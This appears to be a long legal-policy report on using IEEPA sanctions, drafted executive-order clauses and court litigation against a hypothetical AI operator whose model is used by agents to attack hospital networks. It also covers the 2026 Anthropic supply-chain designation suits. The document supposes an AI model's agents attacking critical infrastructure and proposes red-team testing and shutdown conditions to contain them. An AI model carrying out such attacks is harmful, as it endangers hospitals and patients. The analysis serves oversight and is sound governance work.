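### Getting off the list

A blocked company can ask OFAC to remove it from the sanctions list under 31 C.F.R. § 501.807. It can argue that the government got the facts wrong or that the facts have changed. Rusal, En+ and a related power company argued that the facts had changed. They negotiated for eight months and signed binding terms, which the Treasury's letter to Congress describes.

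Deripaska's stake in En+ fell from about 70% to 44.95%. He could vote no more than 35% of the shares, and he received no cash for the shares he gave up. Independent directors took eight of the 12 seats on the En+ board. En+ and Rusal had to certify every month that they were complying, and the U.S. Treasury reserved the right to sanction them again. Cleary Trade Watch (2019) reported that, even after the removal, companies that had used the licenses had to file their transaction reports by February 11, 2019.

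Reseller R could follow this example. If Operator F transferred 15 percentage points of its 60% stake to an independent trustee and received no cash for them, its stake would fall to 45%. Even with 45%, Operator F might still choose the board, so the Treasury should also ask for independent directors. Reseller R would then regain access to its bank accounts. It still could not run Model M, because Operator F would keep an interest in the copy and section 5 would continue to cover it.

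A 2017 law on Russia sanctions also required the Rusal removal to wait 30 days so that Congress could object, according to K&L Gates' *OFAC Announces Intent to Remove Sanctions on UC Rusal plc* (2019). That requirement would not apply to an operator from France or Canada.

### Conditions for running Model M again

Changing Operator F's shareholders would not make Model M any safer, so the operator needs technical conditions instead. There is little to copy. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None gave a complete account of when operation may resume. The draft order states its conditions from the first day, so that Operator F knows what to repair:

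> **Sec. 6. Resumption.** (a) Operator F may ask the Secretary of the Treasury at any time for permission to resume operating Model M. The Secretary shall decide within 30 days of receiving a complete request.
>
> (b) The Secretary shall grant the request if the Secretary of Commerce certifies that:
>
> (i) an independent evaluator has tried at least 3,000 times to make the repaired model attack test networks, including by the methods used in the recorded attacks, and has never succeeded;
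>
> (ii) Operator F has shown, in an unannounced drill, that it can find and close an attacking account within 15 minutes; and
>
> (iii) Operator F has accounted for every copy of the unrepaired weights and runs none of them.
>
> (c) Service shall return in three stages of at least 14 days each: first to hospitals and other dependent services, then to other customers without agents, and then to agents. The Secretary may halt or reverse a stage if attacks resume.
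>
> (d) The Secretary shall remove Operator F from the sanctions list when the third stage ends without an attack.
>
> (e) The Secretary may impose only requirements that help to end the threat described in section 1.

The evaluator makes 3,000 attempts so that a result with no successful attacks gives reasonable confidence that the true success rate is below one in 1,000. If the repaired model still carried out one attack in every 1,000 attempts, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 independent attempts would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. That confidence extends only to attempts like those the evaluator made, and a clever attacker will try other kinds.

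Even that rate is not safe by itself, because someone who tries 10,000 times would succeed about 10 times, so the second condition tests how fast Operator F can close an account. Nobody had shown that Fable 5 was disrupting hospitals, which justifies a stricter standard here than the one Anthropic's repair had to meet, though Operator F might object.

The third condition is the hardest to check. Officials can inspect the sealed copies in the United States, but they can't confirm what runs on the 4,000 accelerators abroad unless Operator F and its home government cooperate. If either refuses, Commerce can't certify the condition and the restrictions stay in place.

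Model M would return in stages, as Fable 5 did, but the draft order fixes the stages in advance. Hospitals come first because the Treasury already has a list of them and they can use the model without agents. Subsection (e) keeps officials from demanding unrelated benefits in exchange for restoring access.

### Reports, renewal and termination

A useful six-monthly report to Congress on Model M would state how many specific licenses the Treasury had granted and refused, how long hospitals waited for a decision, and what the evaluator had found. The National Emergencies Act also calls on each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency, though failing to hold a vote has no consequence.

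The emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the President publishes a notice of continuation in the 90 days before that date and sends it to Congress. The President can end the emergency sooner by proclamation. Congress can also end it by joint resolution, but the President can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds majority in each house.

Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency by a resolution that needed no presidential signature, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that legislative vetoes of this kind are unconstitutional. In 2019 Congress twice voted to end an emergency that President Trump had declared at the southern border. He vetoed both resolutions, and Congress did not override either veto.

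Violations committed during the emergency would remain punishable after it ended. Cloud C, for example, could face a penalty for secretly serving Operator F in the second month.

### The objection that emergencies become permanent

Critics of IEEPA can point out that emergencies declared under it often last for years. Casey and Wilhelm (2022) counted 37 still in effect in April 2022. By January 2024 there were 39, more than half of all the emergencies ever declared under the Act. The cyber emergency of 2015 is in its 12th year and the technology emergency of 2019 is in its eighth. Casey and colleagues note that changes in how Presidents use the Act have led some to question whether its oversight provisions are strong enough.

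The oldest emergency still in force dates from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979. The hostages went home in 1981, but by 2019 six successive Presidents had renewed the emergency every year, largely to keep a legal basis for settling who owned certain property (Federation of American Scientists, 2019). The same could happen with Model M. If hospitals sue Operator F over the outages, they will want the Treasury to keep the operator's money frozen, and officials will have a reason to renew the emergency long after the agents have stopped.

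IEEPA already has an answer to that particular problem. Section 1706 lets the President keep property frozen after an emergency ends if claims against its owner make this necessary. The money for the hospitals can therefore stay where it is without an emergency. For everything else, the draft order adds an expiry date, known as a sunset clause:

> **Sec. 7. Expiry.** (a) The designations and restrictions in this order expire 180 days after its date.
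>
> (b) The President may extend them twice, for up to 90 days each time, after finding that Model M still lacks reliable means of preventing the attacks described in this order. The finding shall rest on a test or inspection made in the previous 30 days, or on a written statement that Operator F refused one. The President shall publish the finding and send the supporting evidence to Congress.
>
> (c) The President shall end the national emergency by proclamation within 5 days after the restrictions expire.

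With both extensions, the restrictions last 360 days, and the proclamation comes no later than the first anniversary. This sunset clause should work better than the annual renewal rule, which has ended few emergencies. An annual notice can repeat last year's text, but an extension under section 7 requires fresh evidence about one model, measured against conditions known since the first night.

The clause has two weaknesses. First, it does not bind anyone the way a statute would. This President or the next could amend the order to delete the expiry date, although the deletion would be public and someone would have to defend it. Second, Operator F could do nothing for 360 days, after which Reseller R would be free to unseal its copy and run it.

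If Model M is still dangerous by then, the President can sign a new order with new findings or ask Congress for a law written for the purpose. A year is enough time for Congress to debate one. The Treasury should tell Congress by about day 270 if it expects to need that law. Otherwise, on day 360 the President will have to choose between letting an unrepaired model back into service and declaring the same emergency again.

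## The first weeks: challenges in court

Operator F will probably sue first. TikTok sued on the day Commerce published its list in 2020, and Operator F has less reason to wait because its American assets are frozen and two thirds of its compute is gone. Reseller R could follow within the week. American customers might need longer to organize, as WeChat's users and Legion LegalTech did. Cloud C would sue last, if at all.

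The choice of court matters because some appeals courts have ruled against the Treasury before, including the Ninth Circuit in the West and the Fifth Circuit, which decided the Tornado Cash case. Operator F is not based in the United States, so it would probably file in Washington or near Cloud C's data centers. Reseller R and the customers can file in the federal court where they are based, and some of the 3,000 customers will be in one of those circuits.

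### Operator F: the order exceeds the statute

Operator F's lawyers would start with *Learning Resources v. Trump*, in which the Supreme Court held 6 to 3 on February 20, 2026, that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. President Trump had used the Act to tax imports from all trading partners, at one point bringing the total rate on most Chinese goods to 145%. He relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are separated by 16 other words in section 1702.

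Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the two words were not enough to give the President the power to tax. The Constitution gives Congress that power. When Congress has delegated it to a President, it has used words such as "duty" and set strict limits, and IEEPA has no such word. The Act also lets the President "regulate" exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing, so the government's reading would have made part of the Act unconstitutional.

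Justice Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. He read "regulate" to include tariffs, partly because the Act lets the President ban imports altogether and a tariff is milder. Roberts replied that a tariff differs in kind because it raises revenue. Both sides took for granted that the Act allows "outright compulsion or prohibition", which helps the government defend the draft order because Section 4 consists of a prohibition and a compulsion.

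It also helps that the majority described the nine verbs as actions for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". Its examples were a ban on diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone and a ban on dealings with people who threatened the Middle East peace process. Cloud C is a domestic actor engaged in foreign commerce because it sells compute to a foreign company. But the Court declined to say how far "regulate" extends, so nothing important in the order should depend on that verb alone.

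The justices split over the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear words from Congress before they accept that it gave the executive a power of vast economic or political significance. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett applied it to the tariffs. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought it unnecessary because an ordinary reading of the Act gave the same answer, and the dissenters would have made an exception for foreign affairs. As a result, no majority has applied the doctrine to IEEPA. Roberts also rejected an exception for emergency statutes, quoting a 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

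Operator F would argue that shutting down an AI model by decree is a major question, but the relatively small amount of money at stake is evidence against this. The government had told the Court that the tariffs could support international agreements worth $15 trillion, and one of the earlier cases that Roberts cites involved nearly $50 billion. If every American customer of Model M paid $2,000 a month, the total would be $72 million a year, about one 700th of that $50 billion. Unlike the tariffs, the order also doesn't use a power that the Constitution reserves to Congress. An order against an operator with hundreds of millions of American users would be harder to defend on this point.

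Some of the newer clauses are still exposed:

- **The command to shut down, section 4(c).** The best precedent is *Dames & Moore*, on the frozen Iranian assets. In February the Court called that case "exceedingly narrow" and recalled that it had found no power in IEEPA to suspend private claims. The part about transferring assets still stands, but a judge could refuse to extend it from moving money to stopping machines.
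- **Foreign subsidiaries, section 4(a).** A subsidiary organized in Ireland could still dispute American jurisdiction over it.
- **The conditions for resuming, section 6.** An opponent would describe the 3,000 test attempts and the unannounced drill as an AI licensing system that Congress never passed. The government would answer that section 1702 mentions licenses expressly, and that section 6 only tells one company how to get one.

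Operator F could also challenge the emergency declaration itself. In the tariff case, the government argued that courts cannot review such a declaration, and the Court did not decide the question. A judge who did review it could check the order's findings (a) to (d) against the logs.

The ban on Cloud C's services has roughly a 90% chance of surviving this suit, and the shutdown command has about an 80% chance. The chance for the clause on foreign subsidiaries is closer to 50%. If a judge struck out only the shutdown command, section 4(a) would still forbid Cloud C to serve Operator F, and License 1 would still permit the work of switching off the machines. These estimates don't account for the informational-materials exemption, which is the greater danger to the bans on sending requests to Model M and sending its weights abroad.

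### Reseller R: frozen without a hearing

Reseller R would claim that the government took away the use of its property without due process, and Operator F can make the same claim. In *Cali v. Trump* (2026), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit considered IEEPA sanctions on Francesca Albanese, an Italian United Nations expert who lives in Tunisia and owns a condominium in Washington. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that foreigners may invoke the Fifth Amendment to protect property in the United States. He cited an earlier case in which a foreign group with a presence in the country had only a small bank account there, much less than Operator F has.

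Courts seldom require notice before a freeze. They look more closely at what officials do afterward, and two charities have won rulings about that conduct. In the KindHearts case (2009), a federal judge in Ohio held that the Treasury had frozen a charity's assets during an investigation without telling the charity enough to respond. In the Al Haramain case (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that the Treasury should have given an Oregon charity its reasons promptly. It also held that the Treasury should have reduced the unfairness of secret evidence, for example by writing an unclassified summary or showing the evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance. The court still upheld the designation because a better procedure would not have changed the result.

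Both courts also held that the freeze was a seizure and that the Treasury had violated the Fourth Amendment by acting without a warrant. Trial judges in Washington have disagreed. The Justice Department can avoid most of this dispute by asking a judge on the second day for a warrant covering Reseller R's accounts and its copy of the weights. The logs and ownership records that support the order should be enough to obtain the warrant.

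The D.C. Circuit has its own demanding precedent. In 2014 it ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The court held that Ralls should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. The draft order promises a written statement of reasons within three days, but it doesn't promise the evidence or an answer to any reply. Two more sentences in the clause on prior notice would fix this:

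> The statement shall include the unclassified evidence for the designation. If the designated person replies in writing, the Secretary shall answer within 10 days.

If the government shows classified evidence to the judge alone under section 1702(c), Reseller R's lawyers can't see it or correct mistakes in it. Much of the evidence about Model M comes from hospitals and Cloud C and is not secret, so officials should rely on those records and use as little classified evidence as they can.

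A hearing before the freeze would have corrected little in Reseller R's case. The order blocks Reseller R because Operator F owns 60% of it, and company records can prove or disprove that in an afternoon. A judge would probably order that more evidence be handed over but leave the freeze in place. The chance that a judge lifts the freeze on this ground is perhaps one in ten, and somewhat higher in the Ninth Circuit if the government never sought a warrant.

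### American customers: speech and the use of a model

Operator F probably can't bring a First Amendment claim of its own. In May 2026, a trial judge blocked the sanctions on Albanese, finding that they probably violated her freedom of speech, but the appeals court suspended most of that injunction in June. Katsas, joined by one of the other two judges, wrote that the First Amendment does not protect the speech of foreigners abroad. The appeal continues, and the Justice Department repeated the argument in its September brief, according to JNS's *First Amendment doesn't protect Albanese's overseas speech, Trump admin says*. Reseller R and the customers are American, so they don't face this obstacle.

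Americans have won lawsuits against the same sanctions program. President Trump's February 2025 order on the International Criminal Court (ICC) forbids giving "funds, goods, or services" to people the government designates. Global Sanctions' *US district court judgments on First Amendment freedom of speech rights* (2025) lists three rulings in suits by researchers or academics who had worked with the ICC. None of the plaintiffs was under sanctions, and the Treasury had not begun enforcement against any of them.

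In one of these cases, *Smith v. Trump*, a federal judge in Maine protected two human rights advocates in July 2025. She objected that the order "broadly prohibits any speech-based services that benefit the Prosecutor", even services unrelated to an investigation of the United States (quoted in Law & Crime's *'Violates the First Amendment'*). A court had reached a similar conclusion about the ICC sanctions of 2020, according to the ACLU's *Court Agrees Trump Administration's ICC Sanctions Likely Violate Advocates' First Amendment Rights*. The ACLU represents the advocates, whose case was still before the trial court in May 2026.

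Section 3(c) of the draft order has nearly the same wording, since it forbids supplying "money, goods, software or services" to Operator F. An American professor who advised the company on safety policy, or wrote an article with one of its engineers, could be violating it. The licenses cover lawyers and people who report security flaws, but not her. Section 3(c) needs an exception:

> This subsection restricts paying a designated person and giving technical help to run Model M. It does not restrict speaking, teaching, writing or publishing with or about a designated person.

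The last sentence relies on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a 2010 Supreme Court decision that let Congress ban expert advice and training for foreign terrorist groups even when that help consists of speech. Operator F is not a terrorist group, so the decision only partly supports the sentence. The exception should be written into the order rather than left to a license, because the judge who first ruled for Albanese's family reasoned that having to depend on a license can itself infringe a constitutional right, according to the ACLU's *Plaintiffs Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026).

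Courts have not settled whether a customer's ordinary use of a model counts as protected speech. The customer sends and receives words, and the Supreme Court has recognized a right to receive publications from abroad since 1965. But in May 2025, in an early ruling against Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

The government's best precedent is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the act of Congress that forced a sale or shutdown of TikTok, although 170 million Americans used the app. The justices assumed that the law burdened speech, but they found that keeping Americans' data from China was an important interest unrelated to what people said, and that the law did not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The government can make the same argument about protecting hospital networks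 from Model M's agents.

A customer who uses Model M only to draft letters would answer that the order burdens far more speech than necessary, because the government could ban agents and leave the chat service alone. Section 6 helps this plaintiff somewhat, since it restores service to customers without agents before it restores agents. The government would reply that this stage comes only after a repair, and that Cloud C cannot tell which customers each running copy serves. That reply is strong in the first week but weakens as engineers learn more.

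The useful precedents on publishing weights are about computer code. Federal appeals courts held in 2000 and 2001 that code can be speech. The second court still upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. Weights are further from speech than code is, since no programmer can read them. Publishing Reseller R's copy would also mean publishing Operator F's property. For closed weights, the ban should survive a First Amendment claim, and section 5(e) already excludes copies from an earlier public release.

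A chat customer has perhaps a one in five chance of winning an injunction against the ban on requests on First Amendment grounds alone. IEEPA's exemption for informational materials raises the chance to one in three or more, because it protects foreign information whether or not a court considers a model's answers to be speech. Between them, the 2020 injunctions on the TikTok and WeChat restrictions rested on both kinds of argument.

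### Cloud C: who pays for the lost business

Cloud C has little reason to fight the order. Section 1702(a)(3) protects it from Operator F's claims over the rental contract, and few companies want to be known for restoring power to agents that attack hospitals. It might still want compensation for lost rent. At the $10 million a month assumed earlier, 180 days without Operator F would cost it about $60 million, less whatever it earned by renting the accelerators to someone else.

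The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Courts have rarely applied this requirement to sanctions. In 1995 a federal appeals court rejected the claim of a New York landlord whose Yugoslav tenants stopped paying rent after the United States closed their offices and froze Yugoslavia's assets. Anyone who does business with foreigners accepts some risk that foreign policy will interrupt it. Cloud C is in much the same position as the landlord, so its claim would very probably fail.

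Operator F's claim would be a little better. Katsas noted in the Albanese case that foreigners can challenge a taking of their property in the United States, citing a 1931 decision in favor of a Russian shipping company. A freeze is usually not a taking because it does not change ownership. But the Supreme Court held in 1984 that the government's disclosure of a company's trade secrets can be a taking, so an evaluator who leaked details of Model M could leave taxpayers with a large bill. A confidentiality agreement would reduce that risk.

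None of these claims can delay the shutdown. A company normally seeks compensation from the federal government afterward, in a separate court, and because it can be paid later, judges don't stop the government's action in the meantime.

### Anthropic's suits over the supply-chain designation

In 2026 two federal courts reviewed a national security measure against Anthropic, an American AI company. The case arose from a contract dispute months before the export-control directive. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted Anthropic's Claude models to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

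On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which let the department exclude it from military procurement. He also barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

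Anthropic sued in California and in Washington on March 9, because the department had used two statutes with different routes to court.

| | California trial court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Whose conduct creates a supply-chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | March 26: preliminary injunction for Anthropic | April 8: designation stays in force |
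| Final ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the government, 2 to 1 |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, denied the company a hearing beforehand, and violated the statute. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. By the end of the case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. Officials had also contradicted themselves, because Hegseth had proposed declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before the designation,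 and afterward the department kept negotiating a contract and told the company that they were "very close". Lin rejected only a separation-of-powers claim and some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing.

The D.C. Circuit majority read its statute more broadly. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that any person may "sabotage" a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. Katsas, who wrote the opinion, found no denial of due process because the department had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and let it respond. He also found no retaliation, since in his view the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for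 its opinions.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed it on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

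The two courts considered largely the same events and ruled 29 days apart. Much of the difference between their rulings comes from the statutes, since Anthropic is plainly a "person" and hard to describe as an "adversary". The government's claim to deference also depended on the record behind it. For Model M, the findings and logs have to exist before the order is signed, and the Treasury must not negotiate a purchase from Operator F in the same week.

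Officials' public statements could also give Reseller R a retaliation claim that no clause in the order could defeat, for example if it had criticized the administration and an official called the order a lesson for the company's arrogance. The Anthropic rulings are a weaker guide to a ban on private dealings, because both statutes in those cases concern what the government and its contractors buy. The California judge accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers, but objected to the wider boycott, which the procurement statute did not authorize. IEEPA lets the President restrict private dealings if there is a foreign interest in the property.

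### The timetable

A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day. It normally lasts up to 14 days, but the judge can extend it. A preliminary injunction comes after both sides have filed evidence and lasts until the end of the case.

| Case | Interval | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, California | Lawsuit to preliminary injunction | 17 |
| Anthropic, California | Lawsuit to final judgment | 171 |
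| Anthropic, Washington | Emergency motion to refusal | 28 |
| Anthropic, Washington | Lawsuit to final judgment | 200 |
| Albanese | Injunction to temporary suspension on appeal | 9 |
| Albanese | Injunction to suspension for the rest of the appeal | 33 |

The draft order's restrictions expire after 180 days unless the President extends them. Even a fast court would take about that long to reach final judgment, so the preliminary rulings will decide most of what happens to Model M.

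At that stage the judge weighs the harm to each side along with the legal arguments. In April the D.C. Circuit expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm but still refused to pause the designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need for AI during an active conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. Operator F's lost revenue would count for about as little against hospital outages. A hospital that sued would be a stronger opponent because it could cite harm to its own patients.

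If the government loses, it can ask the appeals court for a stay, which suspends the injunction during the appeal. The court considers four factors, which the D.C. Circuit (2026) restated in an unrelated case: a strong showing that the government will probably win, irreparable harm to the government without the stay, harm to other parties, and the public interest. The court can also grant an administrative stay, which briefly pauses the injunction while the court reads the papers, as the D.C. Circuit did in *District of Columbia v. Trump* (2025).

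If the agents were using 3,000 of Cloud C's accelerators, a nine-day wait like the one in the Albanese case would give them another 648,000 accelerator-hours. Government lawyers should therefore write the stay motion before the first hearing and ask the trial judge to delay any injunction for a few days. A stay is also useless once the harm is complete. The D.C. Circuit (2026) refused one in a dispute over removing President Trump's name because the removal had already happened. If Reseller R sent the weights abroad the morning after an injunction, no later ruling could bring them back.

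### Relief that leaves the compute ban standing

In June 2025, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* that federal judges probably lack the power to block a policy for everyone when an injunction for the plaintiffs would be enough. A chat customer that wins an injunction against the order can therefore expect an exception for itself, but not for the other 2,999 customers. It could buy access from Operator F's remaining accelerators abroad, while Cloud C's 8,000 accelerators stayed off. Customers could try to sue as a class, and a judge may still be able to set aside a Treasury regulation for everyone. That second risk is another reason to put the main prohibitions in the President's own order.

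The government should offer the judge a narrow remedy before the plaintiff proposes a broad one. For a hospital, this might be a decision on its emergency license within 24 hours. For Reseller R, it could be access to more of the evidence and a larger allowance for lawyers. In the Albanese case, the appeals court issued a similarly narrow stay, which let the government enforce the sanctions but forbade it to violate the two licenses that protected Albanese's husband and daughter.

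Section 5(f) already keeps the bans on weights separate from one another. The whole order needs the same protection:

> **Severability.** If a court suspends any part of this order, or its application to any person, the rest remains in force. Section 4 does not depend on section 3 or section 5.

With this clause, a ruling for a letter writer or a professor would not restart the machines. Even a ruling against section 4 might not restart them at once, because an injunction would stop the government from punishing Cloud C for serving Operator F but would not order Cloud C to serve it. Operator F would have to enforce its rental contract, and Cloud C could respond that attacks on hospitals violate the terms of service.

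## The same order against a purely American operator

Suppose the same agents disrupt the same hospitals, but Operator D runs Model M in place of Operator F. Operator D's shareholders, staff and 3,000 customers are all American. It rents 8,000 accelerators from Cloud C, as Operator F did, and keeps its other 4,000 in Texas. It also owns 60% of Reseller R.

This case is easier in one way, because every machine, manager and known copy of the weights is in the United States and the government can reach them without another country's help. But IEEPA gives the President almost no power over them.

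### The threat and the property

The draft order fails first at its findings. Finding (b) is that the operator makes its decisions outside the United States, and no official could truthfully sign that about Operator D. Without that finding, the threat lacks the substantial foreign source that section 1701 requires.

The order again fails the property requirement, because no foreigner has an interest in Operator D's bank accounts, rental contract, accelerators or weights. Section 3 would therefore have nothing to freeze, and section 4 would require Cloud C to cut off an American company even though nobody the Act covers is involved.

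Fixing one defect in the order would not fix the other. If a foreign intelligence service had built the agents, the threat would be foreign, but the accelerators would still be purely American property. A Canadian bank's lien on the accelerators would give a foreigner an interest in them, but the threat would still be domestic.

The property failure would probably cause trouble sooner than the weak finding. Judges usually defer to the President, so the finding might survive the first hearing. But whether a foreigner has an interest in a particular machine depends on contracts and share registers, which Operator D's lawyers would bring to that hearing.

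The President could still declare a national emergency, because the National Emergencies Act does not require the emergency to have a foreign source. The declaration would make some other emergency statutes available, but not IEEPA.

### How far "any interest" stretches

The government's best authority for a broad reading is Judge Easterbrook's opinion for the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Global Relief Foundation, Inc. v. O'Neill* (2002). Global Relief was an Illinois charity that worked in about 25 places abroad. In December 2001 the Treasury froze its assets while investigating whether it supported terrorism. The charity argued that a company with an American charter is an American citizen and owns its own bank accounts, so no foreigner has an interest in them.

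Easterbrook agreed that the charity was American and legally owned the money. But he held that "interest" includes a beneficial interest, meaning the benefit of property that someone else legally owns. If Osama bin Laden had put his money into an Illinois trust and told the trustee to make it available for al Qaeda's weapons, an American bank would have been the legal owner, but al Qaeda would have had the use of the money. Global Relief spent its funds abroad for the benefit of foreigners, so IEEPA covered those funds.

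OFAC's regulations are also broad. In its brief in *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft*, the U.S. Department of Justice pointed out that OFAC defines "interest" to cover an interest of any nature, direct or indirect. That definition carries less weight now that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

Neither source gives much support to an order against Operator D. Global Relief's purpose was to send money abroad, whereas Operator D spends its money on American staff and machines and serves American customers. Two of the charity's three directors were foreign, but Easterbrook wrote that foreign directors and shareholders do not change a company's citizenship. He added that a foreign beneficial interest does not automatically justify a freeze. Judge Cudahy, who agreed with the result, warned that the idea of an interest "may in some cases be tenuous". The case also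 gives no guidance on deciding whether a threat comes from abroad, because the threat was obviously foreign three months after the September 11 attacks.

### One foreign fact at a time

Government lawyers would look for something foreign about Operator D. The table adds one fact at a time to the otherwise American company.

| Foreign fact | Does a foreigner have an interest in the property? | Does it make the threat foreign? | What a clause based on it could stop |
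|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign investor owns 8% of Operator D | Yes, in the shares and dividends, but not in the machines | No, unless the investor directs the attacks | Selling or voting the shares, and paying the dividends |
| 150 customers are foreign | Yes, in their subscriptions and prepaid balances | Only if some of them run the agents | Service to those customers |
| A factory in Taiwan made the accelerators | No, once the buyer owns them and has paid | No | New deliveries from abroad |
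| 30 engineers are foreign nationals | Yes, in unpaid wages and stock options | No, unless one of them runs the agents for someone abroad | Their pay |
| Operator D runs weights stolen from a foreign company | Yes, in the weights themselves | Doubtful | Running, copying or sending the weights |

Freezing the 8% stake would do almost nothing to stop the deployment, although the stake looks like the simplest basis for an order. If Operator D is worth $10 billion, the order would freeze $800 million of shares and leave all 12,000 accelerators running. The government could argue that an investor who shares in the profits has a beneficial interest in everything the company owns. But Easterbrook asked who could control and use the property, and an investor with 8% can do neither. OFAC's 50 Percent Rule doesn't extend a freeze to a company when blocked owners hold only 8% of it. In 2003 the Supreme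 Court held, under a different statute, that owning a company's shares does not make someone the owner of its assets.

The chips are an even weaker basis for the order. Section 1702 refers to property in which a foreigner "has" an interest, so foreign manufacture alone is not enough. A foreigner would have a real interest in the chips themselves if Operator D still owed the factory money and the factory had kept a claim on them, or if a foreign bank had financed them. The President would still have to explain how that debt was related to attacks on hospitals.

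A clause freezing the foreign engineers' wages would make matters worse, because it would drive away 30 of the people who know how to shut the model down.

The foreign customers matter more, because the agents' builders may be among them. If they are, their accounts are property with a foreign interest and also the source of the threat. The order could then contain this clause:

No US person may provide access to Model M, or compute to run it, to a foreign person whom the Secretary of the Treasury has named as directing agents against critical infrastructure in the United States. Operator D shall close that person's accounts within 2 hours of receiving the name.

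The clause applies only to Operator D's foreign business. The President might not need to declare a new emergency for it, because the 2015 cyber emergency already covers malicious activity directed from abroad. The builders could get around it, though, by opening new accounts under American names the same evening. Operator D also has to be able to identify the named customers. If it can't tell foreign users from American ones, it might switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did in June. Officials should not count on that, because a judge could decide that the order's real purpose was to shut down the whole American service.

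Of the facts in the table, only the theft of the weights could allow the order to take the model itself out of service. A foreign company still owns its files after someone steals them, so section 5 could bar Operator D from running the copy, and the foreign owner would probably support the government in court. The government would still have difficulty showing that the threat comes from abroad, because the theft took place there but an American company runs the model for the agents. The finding would be more convincing if the attacks happened because the foreign developer had left out safeguards.

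Foreign thieves might instead have stolen Operator D's weights and run the agents on machines abroad. That threat would be foreign, and the thieves' accounts and rented machines would be property in which foreigners have an interest. The President could forbid Americans to supply the thieves, much as the draft order does with Operator F, but Operator D's own service would continue.

### The objection that these hooks are pretexts

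Operator D's lawyers would call such facts pretexts. Nearly every large American company has a foreign shareholder, a foreign customer or a machine built abroad. If any one of these brought the whole company under IEEPA, the Act's foreign-interest requirement would exclude almost nobody, and a President could close an American newspaper because it had a subscriber in Toronto. Operator D could also invoke section 1701(b), which allows the President to use the powers only to deal with the declared threat. An order that cited an 8% investor but shut off a service for 3,000 Americans would clearly be aimed at the agents rather than the investor.

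The government would reply that Congress wrote "any interest" and that judges should not second-guess a President's motives when the statute covers the action. That is a fair defense of freezing property in which the foreigner actually has an interest, such as the investor's shares, but it doesn't extend to machines that belong to someone else. The major questions doctrine would further weaken the government's case, because the government would in effect be claiming emergency power over most of American business.

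A drafter can test whether a foreign interest supports a clause by asking whether the clause restricts the property in which the foreigner has that interest, and whether the restriction would reduce the declared threat. The clause on foreign customers meets both conditions and has perhaps a three in four chance of surviving a lawsuit. Its main risk is the informational-materials exemption. A full shutdown based on the 8% stake meets neither condition and has perhaps a one in 20 chance of surviving.

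### Two views of IEEPA

Experts appear to disagree about IEEPA's value for AI. The Institute for Law and AI's memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* counts it among the more promising laws. In *Kicking the Tires*, a Lawfare article, Ball and Frazier (2026) briefly dismiss it, writing that using it to make American companies submit to a review system would require "stretched interpretations" that courts would probably reject.

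Most of the apparent disagreement between the memorandum and Ball and Frazier arises because they address different questions. The memorandum surveys existing laws that could contribute anything to a system for tracking and licensing AI hardware, development and distribution. It deliberately includes unlikely options, and it concludes that existing law could not support a complete system. Both of its examples for IEEPA involve foreign trade. The government could require foreign companies to meet safety conditions before selling subscriptions in the United States, or require American laboratories to pass an evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. Ball and Frazier ask whether the President can make American companies submit new models for government testing before release, including release to other Americans.

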